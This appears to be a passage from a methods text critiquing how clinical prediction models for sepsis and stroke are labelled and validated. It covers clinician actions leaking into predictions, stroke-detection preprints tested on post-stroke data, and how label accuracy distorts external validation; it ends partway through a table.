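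In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examined how well models can predict from records of doctors' actions. They trained models on 42.9 million hospitalizations at 973 American hospitals, using demographic and administrative details and the items the hospital charged for on the first day. The charges showed that a patient had had a blood test or a chest X-ray, but not the result. The researchers compared their models with published ones that used complete health records.

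| Outcome | AUC from charges and administrative data | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

They conclude that a model with similar scores may simply be "looking over clinician's shoulders". The comparison is rough, because the full-record models came from two other hospitals. The gap for deaths is also larger than it looks, since an AUC of 0.89 means wrongly ranking 11% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, more than twice the 5% for an AUC of 0.95. Still, a developer can easily copy the design by training one model on orders and charges alone and another on everything. The difference in their performance roughly measures how much the patient's own measurements add.

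Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and the doctor rules the condition out. The model may still report a high risk because of the order. It may also make the opposite error and miss patients like the dizzy woman, whose record contains no order for a scan.

### The updated model and its label

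Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It told *Becker's Hospital Review* that it had changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus ("Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm"). The new version learns from Sepsis-3 labels, and each hospital system retrains it on its own past patients.

Wong and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted scores from before the patient met Sepsis-3. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier, the range fell only to 0.80–0.90. The old version did worse on the same patients by every measure, so easier patients don't explain the improvement. In the cases it caught, the new model flagged sepsis a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order,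 depending on the site.

The result is much better than the old model's 0.47, but it leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back yet, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before their count came back. Many of them may have been so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert. At Michigan, the excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all cases there. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

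The new label still depends on doctors. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so the model learns to pick out patients whom doctors will treat for an infection and whose organs are failing. A good score on predictions made before the first order shows that the model can identify these patients some hours ahead, but not that it finds patients whom doctors would have missed altogether. Such patients never get the label, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. The label's onset may also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

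### The same patients under three definitions

Sepsis-3 is one of several definitions of sepsis in use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the updated Epic model on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States and scored it against Sepsis-3, SEP-1 and the Adult Sepsis Event. Hospitals use SEP-1, which requires signs of inflammation together with organ damage, to report their quality of care to the government. The Adult Sepsis Event is used for public health surveillance and requires a longer course of antibiotics. The PPV and warning time in the table are for a threshold that balances sensitivity against specificity.

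| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUC, patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

Every column uses the same model and patients, so the definition alone changes the AUC by 9 points overall and by 15 among patients admitted through the emergency department. It also changes the number of sepsis cases by a factor of 2.5. The model was trained on Sepsis-3, but its AUC is highest for a different definition. One possible reason is that SEP-1's signs of inflammation include heart rate and temperature, and vital signs are among the model's inputs.

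Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and concluded that the updated model did not lose significant accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the first order for cultures or antibiotics marked recognition. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while their summary measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This is probably because the lactate cut-off left a group of patients in which sepsis was more common and the healthy patients were harder to tell from the sick ones. The drop in AUC shows that the test's result depends on which order marks recognition, but if that explanation is right, it does not measure how much the model relies on doctors.

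### Treatment that changes the label

A doctor who treats an infection early may prevent the organ damage that the sepsis label requires. The patient then never meets the label's definition, and a correct warning from the model counts as a false alarm.

Suppose the condition in the first section's table of 1,000 patients is sepsis that will develop under usual care. The model flags 80 of the 100 patients who would develop it, along with 90 others. If doctors act on the alerts and early antibiotics prevent organ damage in 30 of the 80, the records will show only 70 cases, of which the model flagged 50. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 71%, and its PPV from 47% to 29%. Both fall further as treatment prevents more cases. If the antibiotics prevented organ damage in all 80, the only recorded cases would be the 20 that the model missed, and its measured sensitivity would be zero.

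Alerts can also raise the score. Suppose 20 of the 90 false alarms are for patients whose kidneys are failing because of dehydration. If the alert leads doctors to take a culture and start antibiotics as a precaution, these patients meet both Sepsis-3 conditions, and the study counts their alerts as correct.

Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may have inflated their results in this second way, since the model was already running in the four health systems. They found that sepsis was no more common than before, and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version, so the new ones were not a sudden change. But the unchanged rate is weak reassurance. If early treatment removed 20 cases from the records and precautionary antibiotics added 20, the hospital would still count 100 cases, 80 of them flagged, and the prevalence, sensitivity and PPV would stay the same although 40 labels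 had changed.

Dutta and colleagues ran the model every 15 minutes without showing doctors the scores, so alerts could not affect care. The data still reflect treatment that doctors start on their own. Patients whose doctors treat infections promptly will look low-risk, as the pneumonia patients with asthma did. It would take a controlled comparison to find out whether acting on the alerts helps patients.

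### A procedure for testing the claim

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) turns these concerns into a procedure. The procedure starts from the developer's claimed use for the model, because the evidence needed depends on that use.

1. State which patients the model is for, at what stage of their care, what it predicts and how far ahead.
2. For each important input, record when staff collected it, when the result was ready and when it became visible in the record. Then find out why it exists. A blood pressure reading may come from a routine round or from a nurse's worry, so deleting the orders from the inputs does not remove every trace of suspicion.
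3. Choose an event that marks the moment when clinicians recognised the problem, and count only predictions made before it. Decide in advance what to do with routine screening orders and with patients who have no such event.
4. Repeat the analysis with other plausible events. A note of suspicion may come early but is often missing, treatment usually comes later, and a diagnosis code may come days later.
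5. Report how well the model ranks patients and whether its predicted risks match the real rates, both for this stage of care.
6. Run the model silently at the hospital that will use it, to check that the inputs arrive in time.

An earlier cut-off changes which patients are included, the time left before the outcome and the share of cases, as in the lactate result above. The fall in AUC between two cut-offs therefore does not isolate how much clinicians' judgment contributed.

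Some developers make the stronger claim that their model recognises deterioration before doctors do. To support this, Yang and colleagues ask for a reference standard that depends neither on the model nor on what happened to the patient afterwards. Reviewers read each record as it stood at a given hour, without knowing the outcome, and judge whether the patient had already departed from the expected course. The records must include patients who later turned out to be fine. The developer then scores the model against these judgments, counts its false alerts per day of patient care, and compares the times.

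Suppose reviewers see nothing wrong in a patient's record as of 06:00 but clear deterioration as of 10:00, and the first culture order came at 15:00. The doctors therefore ordered cultures 5 to 9 hours after the deterioration became visible. An alert at 05:00 was a forecast. An alert at 08:00 could be a forecast or a recognition of visible deterioration, and the data cannot settle which. An alert at 12:00 was a recognition, three hours before the order. Only the 12:00 alert supports the stronger claim, and only relative to the culture order, since the doctor may have been worried for hours before placing it.

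Yang and colleagues present no data, so nobody yet knows how much work the full procedure takes or how well reviewers would agree on the hour when a patient began to deteriorate. The disagreements between expert readers in earlier sections suggest that agreement could be poor. The first five steps take much less work because they need only time-stamped records, and most of them match what Kamran and colleagues did for the first Epic model.

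### When clinicians' actions are legitimate inputs

Researchers disagree about whether to call an antibiotic order a leak. Kamran and colleagues call it one, as do the *REFORMS* standards. Yang and colleagues use the word only for information that was not available when the prediction was made, such as a discharge code. An order placed at 13:00 is in the record at 14:00, so a prediction at 14:00 may use it. Hagmann and colleagues make a similar point about the measurements in a disease definition, which doctors properly use to diagnose the disease.

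The argument is sound for a model that works at a later stage of care. Once doctors have started treating a patient for sepsis, they still need to know whether the patient is likely to need intensive care, and the choice of antibiotic and the number of repeat tests are useful evidence. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest comparing a model based on doctors' actions with one that reads the patient's scan. If the first rates a patient as low-risk and the second rates the same patient as high-risk, either the scan model is wrong or the doctors have overlooked something, and someone should review the case.

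A developer who takes this route has to test the model on patients at that later stage. The AUC of 0.87 that Kamran and colleagues found over the whole stay would not be enough, because much of it may come from ranking treated patients above patients nobody suspected of having sepsis. A doctor choosing between two patients on antibiotics needs to know how well the model ranks treated patients against each other. The AUC among those patients could be far lower, just as the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues excluded patients who went straight home from the emergency department.

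## Match the label to the moment the model should detect: the case of stroke

Most sepsis models learn from measurements taken before the label's onset time, but some models meant to warn of a stroke learn from people who have already had one. A stroke changes the heartbeat and blood flow in the brain, so such a model may detect after-effects that its developers mistake for early signs. Epidemiologists call this mistake reverse causation.

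One example is Melaguard, a planned wearable device. *Detecting Neurovascular Instability from Multimodal Physiological Signals Using Wearable-Compatible Edge AI* (Truong, Hoang and Truong, preprint, March 2026) describes its design and first tests. In "neurovascular instability", the brain no longer keeps its blood flow steady. Truong and colleagues think this may begin hours to years before a stroke. They want to detect it before any damage shows on a scan, but their label is whether a person has had a stroke.

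### What Melaguard measures

In a healthy brain, small arteries widen when blood pressure falls and narrow when it rises, which keeps blood flow nearly constant. Melaguard would check for a failure of this control indirectly, using four signals.

- Heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. Low variability can mean that the nerves that control the heart are working poorly.
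- The perfusion index is the size of each pulse in the skin relative to the steady background. It comes from photoplethysmography (PPG), in which a sensor shines light into the skin and records how the light changes as blood passes. Smartwatches and hospital finger clips both use PPG.
- Oxygen saturation is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen.
- Phase coherence is how closely blood flow in the two halves of the brain keeps in step.

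A formula combines these signals into an instability score from 0 to 100, where higher is healthier. The device would refer anyone below 60 to a doctor.

Truong and colleagues first tested a small neural network on 10,000 simulated cases and got an AUC of 0.88. This was the only test in which the label was instability itself. But the simulation's designers chose how instability changes the signals, so the result shows only that the network can recover their assumptions.

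The main clinical test used recordings from 84 people who had had an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) and 88 healthy controls. The network separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.755 (95% interval 0.630 to 0.778), a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 40.0%.

The instability score did not separate the stroke patients from the controls. It averaged 50.0 in the patients and 49.6 in the controls (p = 0.856, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 86% of the time). The average healthy person scored low enough for a referral. If the scores follow a bell curve, the device would have referred about three-quarters of each group.

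Truong and colleagues blame missing data for the failure of the score, which was built to represent the target. That is a fair point. Phase data existed for only 69 of the 172 people, and the dataset had no finger-clip oxygen readings, so nobody has tested the score as designed. Still, the AUC of 0.755 came from a different calculation, a network trained to tell stroke patients from controls, so it measures how well the network predicts the label rather than the target.

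Missing data could also have helped the network. Heart-rate variability from one set of recordings was available for 40 of the 84 stroke patients but only 28 of the 88 controls. Predicting stroke whenever this measurement was available would give an AUC of 0.58. Whether the network could use this pattern depends on how the developers filled the gaps.

### When the recordings took place

PhysioNet describes the dataset *Cerebral Vasoregulation in Elderly with Stroke* as coming from a study of the *effects* of stroke on blood-flow control, which compared people who had had strokes with people who had not. The grant abstract, on Grantome, describes a plan to enrol patients more than six months after a first stroke. *Cerebral flow velocities during daily activities depend on blood pressure* (Novak, Hu and colleagues, 2010), the paper PhysioNet lists for the dataset, reports on 43 of these patients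 an average of 6.1 years after their strokes.

Melaguard is meant to detect instability before structural damage, but the stroke patients already had that damage, which doctors had documented on brain scans. Only the controls could have been in that earlier state, and some of them may have been. Over half of Novak and colleagues' controls (35 of 67) had high blood pressure, which can impair blood-flow control over the years. The controls had no history of stroke, but the Hamburg scans in the first section show how often people have undiagnosed stroke lesions.

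A past stroke can also explain why the signals differed. Heart-rate variability over 24 hours averaged 96 milliseconds in the stroke patients and 111 in the controls, and Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to the known disturbance of the nervous system after a stroke. Salinet, Panerai and Robinson also treat impaired blood-flow control after a stroke as established in *The Longitudinal Evolution of Cerebral Blood Flow Regulation after Acute Ischaemic Stroke* (2014). Treatment is another possible cause. Novak and colleagues matched the groups on age and sex, but more of the stroke patients had high blood pressure (32 of 43). The team also took patients off their blood pressure drugs for three days before the tests, and stopping such drugs can affect the heartbeat.

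Truong and colleagues list six limitations, but the timing of the recordings is not among them. The preprint's main claim is that instability is detectable "prior to structural pathology", and a dataset with no recordings from before a stroke cannot support that claim.

The dataset does contain a more direct measure of the target. Novak and colleagues used ultrasound through the skull to track blood flow in the brain's middle arteries, and compared its rises and falls with those of blood pressure. If the arteries are regulating flow, the two waves are out of step. If flow simply follows pressure, they move together. The results, in degrees out of step, were:

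| | Stroke patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the stroke (or a matched side) | 4.7° | 22.2° |
| Other side | 9.0° | 20.4° |

Truong and colleagues used only the difference between the two sides of the brain. Control was poor on both sides after a stroke, so subtracting one side from the other removes most of the signal. The group averages above differ between sides by 4.3° in stroke patients and 1.8° in controls, a much smaller contrast than the one between the columns. This may be why the difference between sides did not distinguish the groups (p = 0.829).

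Even the direct measure overlaps considerably between people who have had a stroke and people who haven't. Individual values varied by about 20° around each group's average, so if they follow a bell curve, the measure on the side of the stroke would have an AUC of about 0.72 for stroke status. Stroke status is therefore a rough label for unstable blood flow, even if the target drops the words "before structural damage", because some people control their blood flow well after a stroke and others control it poorly without having had one. A better use of the dataset would be to take the direct measure as the label and test whether the other signals predict it among the controls. Truong and colleagues had phase data for 35 controls, which is enough for a first look but not for a reliable answer.

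### Whether imperfect labels excuse the score

Truong and colleagues trained a network to tell stroke patients from controls, and it did so with an AUC of 0.755. They concede that their labels record who had a stroke, not who has unstable blood flow. They argue that this makes their task harder than recognising past strokes, so the AUC is a meaningful start. But the AUC measures how well the network separates the two groups it was trained on, not how well it would do the harder task.

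The argument could still work if the label were a noisy version of the target and its errors were independent of the network's. Label errors would then have lowered the measured AUC, and the formula for label error would give the true AUC. As an invented example, suppose 80% of the stroke patients and 20% of the controls have unstable blood flow. The label's PPV and NPV are then both 80%, the factor is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.60, and the true AUC is 0.5 + 0.255 / 0.60 = 0.925. If 30% of the controls had unstable blood flow, the factor would be 0.50 and the true AUC would be 1.01, which is impossible.

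Those figures use the looser target of unstable blood flow at any time. Under the stated target, no stroke patient counts as a case, because each already has a damaged area of brain. A perfect detector of the stated target would flag none of the stroke patients and perhaps some of the controls, so its AUC against this label would be 0.5 or lower. The network's AUC of 0.755 must therefore come from something other than the target.

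Independence is also implausible, because the stroke produces both the label and some of the changes in the signals. If everybody's signals were normal until a stroke and changed only afterwards, the network could reach an AUC of 0.755 on this dataset but only 0.5 on people about to have a stroke. The dataset cannot rule this out. Imperfect labels can make a score too low or too high, so they are no reason to treat a middling score as a good one.

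### A second dataset, and age

Truong and colleagues also used fingertip pulse recordings, each 2.1 seconds long, from a hospital in Guilin, China. They compared 45 people whose medical records listed a stroke or poor blood supply to the brain with 68 people labelled normal. The network's AUC was 0.923.

The patients averaged 69 years of age and the normal group 47, and a model that used only age had an AUC of 0.872. Truong and colleagues call the full model's gain of 0.051 over age alone significant, but the 95% interval for the full model's AUC, 0.869 to 0.968, includes 0.872. A proper test would compare the two models on the same patients.

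In the first of two further checks, they removed age from the inputs of another model, a random forest, and its AUC barely changed (0.927 to 0.923). They conclude that the model does not use age as a shortcut. This does not follow, because arteries stiffen with age and blood pressure tends to rise, so the pulse and blood pressure can reveal roughly how old somebody is, just as the X-rays in an earlier section revealed the patient's sex. Blood pressure was the most important input, and it may also have been part of the label. The hospital's records have a category for normal blood pressure, and if that was the "normal" group, the people in it could not have had high readings.

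The second check is better because it covers only people aged 60 or over, whose ages were closer together. The random forest's AUC in this group was 0.933, which is some evidence of a signal beyond age. But that result comes from 35 patients and 16 normal people, and the same model scored 0.856 among people aged 55 or over. Neither check addresses timing. The diagnoses came from medical records, and Truong and colleagues do not report how long after the illness each recording was made.

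A third dataset was used to check whether a light sensor can replace the heart tracing (ECG) from the main test. In 42 intensive care recordings, one measure of heart-rate variability averaged 14.5 milliseconds higher from the light sensor than from the ECG, with a spread of ±81.5 milliseconds. Stroke patients and controls in the main test differed by 9 milliseconds on the same measure. Measurement error from a wearable's light sensor could therefore hide much of the difference that the network relied on.

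### What a flag would mean

Suppose Melaguard screened 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) had had a stroke. At the reported sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 91 of the 100 and 5,940 of the other 9,900, so the PPV would be 91 / 6,031 = 1.5%. The preprint reports a PPV of 59% in a test where half the people had had a stroke.

Flagging six people in ten would thus raise the chance from 1% to 1.5%. That 1.5% is the chance that a flagged person has *already had* a stroke, which a doctor can usually find out by asking. The chance that a flagged person has unstable blood flow, or will have a stroke next year, is unknown. Truong and colleagues defend the many false alarms by arguing that missing someone who is about to have a stroke is worse. This may be true, but the test did not measure how many such people the device would catch.

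### Recordings from before the event

Recording people before their strokes is difficult because few are wearing a monitor at the time. Liu, Ding and Zhang (2026), in *In-Hospital Stroke Prediction from PPG-Derived Hemodynamic Features*, studied patients who had a stroke in hospital while a finger clip was already recording their pulse. They trained a model on 176 intensive care patients in Boston and tested it on 158 emergency patients from a second database.

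Hospital records rarely give the time of such a stroke in a usable form, so Liu and colleagues had a language model extract it from doctors' notes, and physicians checked the results. In a sample of 100 cases, 95 extracted times were within 15 minutes of the time neurologists gave. If the notes described a new stroke but gave no onset time, the software used the time of the note, which is usually later than the stroke.

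Liu and colleagues trained and scored the model only on patients who had strokes, using earlier recordings of the same patients as controls. With a four-hour warning period, the model had to flag recordings from 3 hours 45 minutes to 15 minutes before the stroke, but not those from 8 hours to 4 hours 15 minutes before it. They discarded the half hour between the two periods and the last 15 minutes before the stroke.

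Their main result is the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity).

The F1 score gives no credit for correctly not flagging a recording. A rule that always warns has a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV equal to the share of recordings that count as warnings. With the four-hour period, that share is 210 of 435 minutes, or 48%, so the rule's F1 is 2 × 0.48 / 1.48 = 0.65. The share was higher in the real data, presumably because many recordings did not reach back eight hours. The model's published accuracy, PPV and sensitivity imply shares of 66%, 79% and 89% for the three warning periods.

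| Warning period | F1 of always warning, from the window lengths | F1 of always warning, from the real shares | F1 of the model | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.65 | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.65 |
| 5 hours | 0.77 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.69 |
| 6 hours | 0.86 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.75 |

The model did no better than a rule that always warns. The rule's F1 rises with longer observation because more of the recordings count as warnings. The model's F1 rises in the same way, though Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that longer observation helps. In the second database, warnings made up between 91% and 99.7% of the recordings, so always warning would have had an F1 of 0.955 to 0.999, while the model's was 0.926 to 0.989.

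The AUC does not depend on the share of warnings, and it shows a modest ability to tell later recordings from earlier ones (0.56 to 0.71 in the second database). But anything that changes during a hospital stay could produce that, such as sedation, fluids or the time of day. The model's inputs may also encode how much time has passed. Several of them, including the most influential, measure how far the pulse has moved from its value at the start of the recording. Early recordings are necessarily close to that value, and they are the ones labelled normal.

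### The follow-up study

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke*, extend this work and qualify much of it. They now describe the stroke time as the moment staff *recognised* the stroke, because sedation or confusion often hides its onset. For the emergency patients, they think the hours before recognition more often reflect late diagnosis of a stroke that had already begun. If a doctor had recognised the dizzy woman's stroke four hours after she arrived, the design would have labelled most of those hours as warning of the stroke.

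All 176 Boston patients had a diagnosis code for bleeding in or around the brain, and 69 of 175 admissions had more than one recorded stroke time. Ding and colleagues describe patients who were already in hospital with a brain haemorrhage and then got worse. Many of the recordings from "before the stroke" may therefore come after an earlier stroke, as in the Melaguard test.

The new study also has a group of patients without strokes, aged 65 or over with high blood pressure or diabetes, whom staff monitored for at least a day. Its results can be compared with those of the first study because both use the same models and cut-offs. The middle column is calculated from the published accuracy, PPV and sensitivity.

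| Warning period | Flagged recordings in the hours before a stroke | Flagged recordings of the same patients earlier | Flagged recordings of patients without a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 98% | 96% | 17% |
| 5 hours | 96% | 87% | 29% |
| 6 hours | 99.8% | 99% | 29% |

The model flagged stroke patients at nearly all times and other patients much less often. It seems to have learned to recognise the kind of patient but hardly anything about when the stroke would come. An existing brain haemorrhage and its treatment could explain that, as could a flaw in the first study's testing that Ding and colleagues disclose. The software had kept each recording in one part of the data but had not done the same for each patient, so the model could be tested on patients whose data it had been trained on.

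In a stricter analysis, they kept each patient's recordings together and measured changes in the pulse against a baseline taken 15 to 30 minutes before each recording, which removes most of the effect of time of day. They report that the model then separated the two periods poorly across patients. They suggest that the change before a stroke may be small compared with the differences between people, and so detectable only against each person's own normal pulse. They acknowledge that a weak signal would give the same result.

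The F1 comparisons remain hard to interpret. The model scored 0.123 higher than one that used only heart rate, but 88% of the recordings in that comparison were warnings, so a model that always warned would have scored 0.93. When the simpler model also used heart-rate variability, the advantage shrank to 0.049, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

Ding and colleagues reduced false alarms by requiring five flagged recordings in a row. At the six-hour setting, 17% of the Boston controls still had an alert. A similar rule gave an alert before the stroke was recognized for 168 of 174 Boston stroke patients, but for only 46 of 112 emergency patients, most of whom had less than an hour of usable recording. If 1% of monitored patients had a stroke and the Boston rates held, about 5% of alerts would be for stroke patients.

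The study's best-designed comparison is small. It matched patients who had a stroke with similar patients who did not, and gave each control an invented "stroke time" after a similar length of monitoring, so that any change that comes from simply being in hospital should appear in both groups. After adjusting for heart rate, the team found no consistent drift over time in the model's leading feature, the time each pulse takes to rise to its peak, in either the 20 stroke patients or the 21 controls. The link between rise time and heart rate seemed to weaken before a stroke, but only five to seven stroke patients contributed to each half of that comparison, and the 95% interval for the difference from controls ran from −0.72 to 1.54.

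### People labelled "pre-stroke"

Some studies label people "pre-stroke" without waiting to see whether they have a stroke. *Early Pre-Stroke Detection via Wearable IMU-Based Gait Variability and Postural Drift Analysis* (Chaipan and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a model trained to sort people into healthy, pre-stroke and stroke groups, using recordings of how they walked and stood from a motion sensor on the lower back. The paper reports an average AUC of 0.785.

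The model did worst on the pre-stroke group, the one that matters for screening, which is not visible in the average. The AUC was 0.65 for that group, compared with 0.84 for the healthy group and 0.87 for the stroke group. Chaipan and Aueawatthanaphisut do not explain how they decided who was pre-stroke, and they did not follow anybody up, so nobody knows whether these people went on to have strokes. They acknowledge this and call for studies that link early signs to later events. Without that evidence, the pre-stroke group's intermediate walking pattern could reflect age, an earlier minor stroke or a bad knee.

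### A study that could settle the claim

Melaguard's claim has two parts: that the device detects unstable blood flow, and that unstable blood flow precedes strokes. One study could test both.

1. Enrol people who have never had a stroke, and scan everyone's brain at the start to find silent damage.
2. Record the wearable signals. On the same day, measure blood-flow control directly with ultrasound and continuous blood pressure, and have people who have not seen the wearable's output analyse the results.
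3. Score the device against the direct measure. This tests the first part of the claim and needs no follow-up.
4. Follow everyone for several years and scan them again at the end, so that the label does not depend on who went to a doctor.
5. Match each person who has a stroke with several who have not, of the same age and sex, with similar blood pressure and drugs, and compare recordings from the same point in the study. The device should also beat a model that uses only age and blood pressure.

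Beishon, Minhas and colleagues (2020), in *INFOMATAS multi-center systematic review and meta-analysis individual patient data*, note that small samples and differences between studies have hampered earlier attempts to pool research on blood-flow control after stroke. The team should therefore also check the direct measure by repeating it on another day in some participants, to see how much it varies in the same person. The team needs the whole cohort to calculate a PPV, since matching makes strokes look far more common than they are.

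Follow-up is the expensive part of the study. If 1% of participants have a stroke each year, following 5,000 people for two years would yield about 100 strokes, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 6 percentage points. Repeating the analysis without strokes that occurred within days of a recording would also help, because some of those strokes may already have begun when the recording was made. A hospital version could be smaller. It would count a recording as "before the stroke" only if it ended before staff last saw the patient well, and its main result would use matched controls with invented stroke times.

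If the device predicted strokes but not the direct measure of instability, it might be detecting something else, such as an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form. It would still be useful, but as a product with a different target. If it predicted the direct measure but not strokes, it would detect instability, but there would be little reason to screen for it.

Truong and colleagues plan a pilot with 20 people who have just had a stroke, 20 healthy people and 20 who have had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage whose symptoms pass. The first two groups would repeat the design of the original test. The third is more promising because these people have a raised risk of a full stroke, and the device would record them before any stroke happened. But even if one in ten of them had a stroke during follow-up, the study would have only two cases.

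## Test whether measured performance carries over to other hospitals

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use to build it. The stroke-warning model from Boston was tested this way on emergency patients from a second database. A good result makes it less likely that the model works only on the patients it learned from. But if the second hospital uses the same surrogate label, a good result shows only that the model's predictions still match that label.

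### A second hospital with the same coding habit

Suppose the label in the running example is a stroke code, and its 450 false positives are people whose old strokes coders recorded as new. A model that has learned this coding error flags 560 of the 800 correctly coded new strokes (70%) and 400 of the 450 old ones, so its measured sensitivity is 960 / 1,250 = 76.8%. If it also flags 70% of the uncoded new strokes, its true sensitivity is 70%.

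A second hospital whose coders share the habit will also measure 76.8%, and the developers will conclude that their result held up. At a third hospital, coders make the mistake with only 90 patients, of whom the model flags 80, so the measured sensitivity is 640 / 890 = 71.9%. The developers would see sensitivity fall by about five points there, even though that hospital measured the model most accurately.

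Testing on later patients from the same institution has this weakness too, because an institution's coding habits tend to last. *Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe* describes a model trained on 527,027 patients who last visited New York University's health system in or before 2015 and tested on 469,357 who visited later. The test covers changes in patients and medical practice over time, but both groups come from the same system's records.

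*Decision support tools for pancreatic cancer detection* tested three tools in Australia using a more independent label. The tools' inputs came from general practitioners' records, but the outcomes came from the state of Victoria's cancer registry. A correct warning therefore would not count as a false alarm just because a practitioner forgot to record the cancer. The registry still does not include cancers that nobody diagnosed.

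### The same model with a different score

A score can also change when the model and the patients stay the same. In the next table, two hospitals each have 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have the condition. At both, the model's true sensitivity and specificity are 90%, and the label correctly marks 80% of cases. The hospitals differ only in how often the label wrongly marks a patient without the condition.

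| | Label specificity 95% | Label specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive label | 1,250 | 890 |
| Of these, patients with the condition | 800 (64%) | 800 (90%) |
| Of these, patients the model flags | 765 | 729 |
| Measured sensitivity | 61% | 82% |
| Measured specificity | 88% | 88% |
| Measured AUC, if the true AUC is 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The whole difference in measured performance comes from 360 fewer wrong labels at the second hospital. A developer who saw only the last three rows might instead credit that hospital with easier patients or better data from its monitors.

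Label accuracy can differ between real hospitals. At the two New Zealand hospitals where Corbin and colleagues rechecked stroke codes, the PPVs were 62% and 66% before the recheck and 91% and 80% after it. A perfect model's sensitivity, measured against the codes, would therefore differ by 11 points between the two hospitals. The size of the gap is uncertain because the audit covered only 67 records, all from patients whom the clinicians' study had not listed.

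The accuracy of stroke codes also depends on which records they come from. *Measurement of quality of stroke care with national electronic health records* cites a British PPV of 94% for stroke codes in the main position of a hospital record, 80% in general practice records and 57% in death records. The average PPV was 83% for strokes caused by a blockage and 52% for those caused by bleeding. Two regions could therefore use the same definition of stroke and get labels of very different quality, because one relies more on death records or has more bleeding strokes.

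### A cancer model that passed its outside test

A model can also carry over well because it detects something broader than its target. In *Mitigation of outcome conflation in predicting patient outcomes using electronic health records* (2025), Reincke and Aghaeepour tested a leading model that predicts pancreatic cancer from the sequence of disease codes in a patient's record. The model performed well on an independent group of 2.3 million patients, but its scores were also correlated with ovarian cancer, which it was not meant to predict. The researchers suspected confounders, meaning factors linked to both diseases.

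An invented example shows why the usual test misses this. Of 100,000 people, 100 develop pancreatic cancer and 100 develop ovarian cancer. The records of 5,000 people mention unexplained weight loss, including those of 60 people from each cancer group. A model that flags weight loss has a sensitivity of 60% for pancreatic cancer and a specificity of 95%, but its specificity among the ovarian cancer patients is only 40%. Those 60 false alarms lower the overall specificity by 0.06 percentage points, too little to notice in a test on the whole population. A second hospital would get the same result, since weight loss accompanies both cancers there too.

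Reincke and Aghaeepour also ran a clinical simulation, in which confounders reduced the specificity of models that predict a single outcome. They then trained a model to predict several types of cancer at once. In both the real records and the simulation, this model distinguished the cancers better than the single-outcome model did, and it preserved performance.

A plausible reason is the training penalty. For a single-outcome model, the 100 ovarian cancer patients are a tiny part of the 99,900 people without pancreatic cancer, so confusing the two cancers adds almost nothing to the penalty. A model that must also predict ovarian cancer is penalized for that confusion, so training encourages it to use codes, such as one for jaundice, that point to one cancer more than the other.

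Some of the overlap is correct, because weight loss does raise the chance of pancreatic cancer and a model should raise its score for anyone who has it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough formula, the single-outcome model would learn the correct pancreatic risk for every record, and training on other cancers could not improve it. The gain therefore probably comes from the limits of real data and models. Training on several cancers also does not correct for cancers missing from the records.

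Any developer can run a simple version of this check by testing a finished model on patients with related conditions that it is not supposed to detect. The AUC calculated only on pancreatic and ovarian cancer patients is especially useful. In the invented example it would be 0.5, because the model flags 60% of each group.

### Codes, notes and chart review select different stroke patients

A second hospital may build its label from different parts of the record, which changes which patients the test covers. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning for Identifying Incident Stroke*, had chart reviews of 4,914 patients in Minnesota with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Of these, 1,773 had a diagnosis code for stroke after that diagnosis, and reviewers confirmed a new stroke in 740 of them (42%). The table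 divides the 1,773 by whether the record also held a procedure code related to stroke or a mention of a current stroke that software found in the doctors' notes.

| In the record | Patients | Confirmed strokes | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code, procedure code and notes | 1,033 | 654 | 63% |
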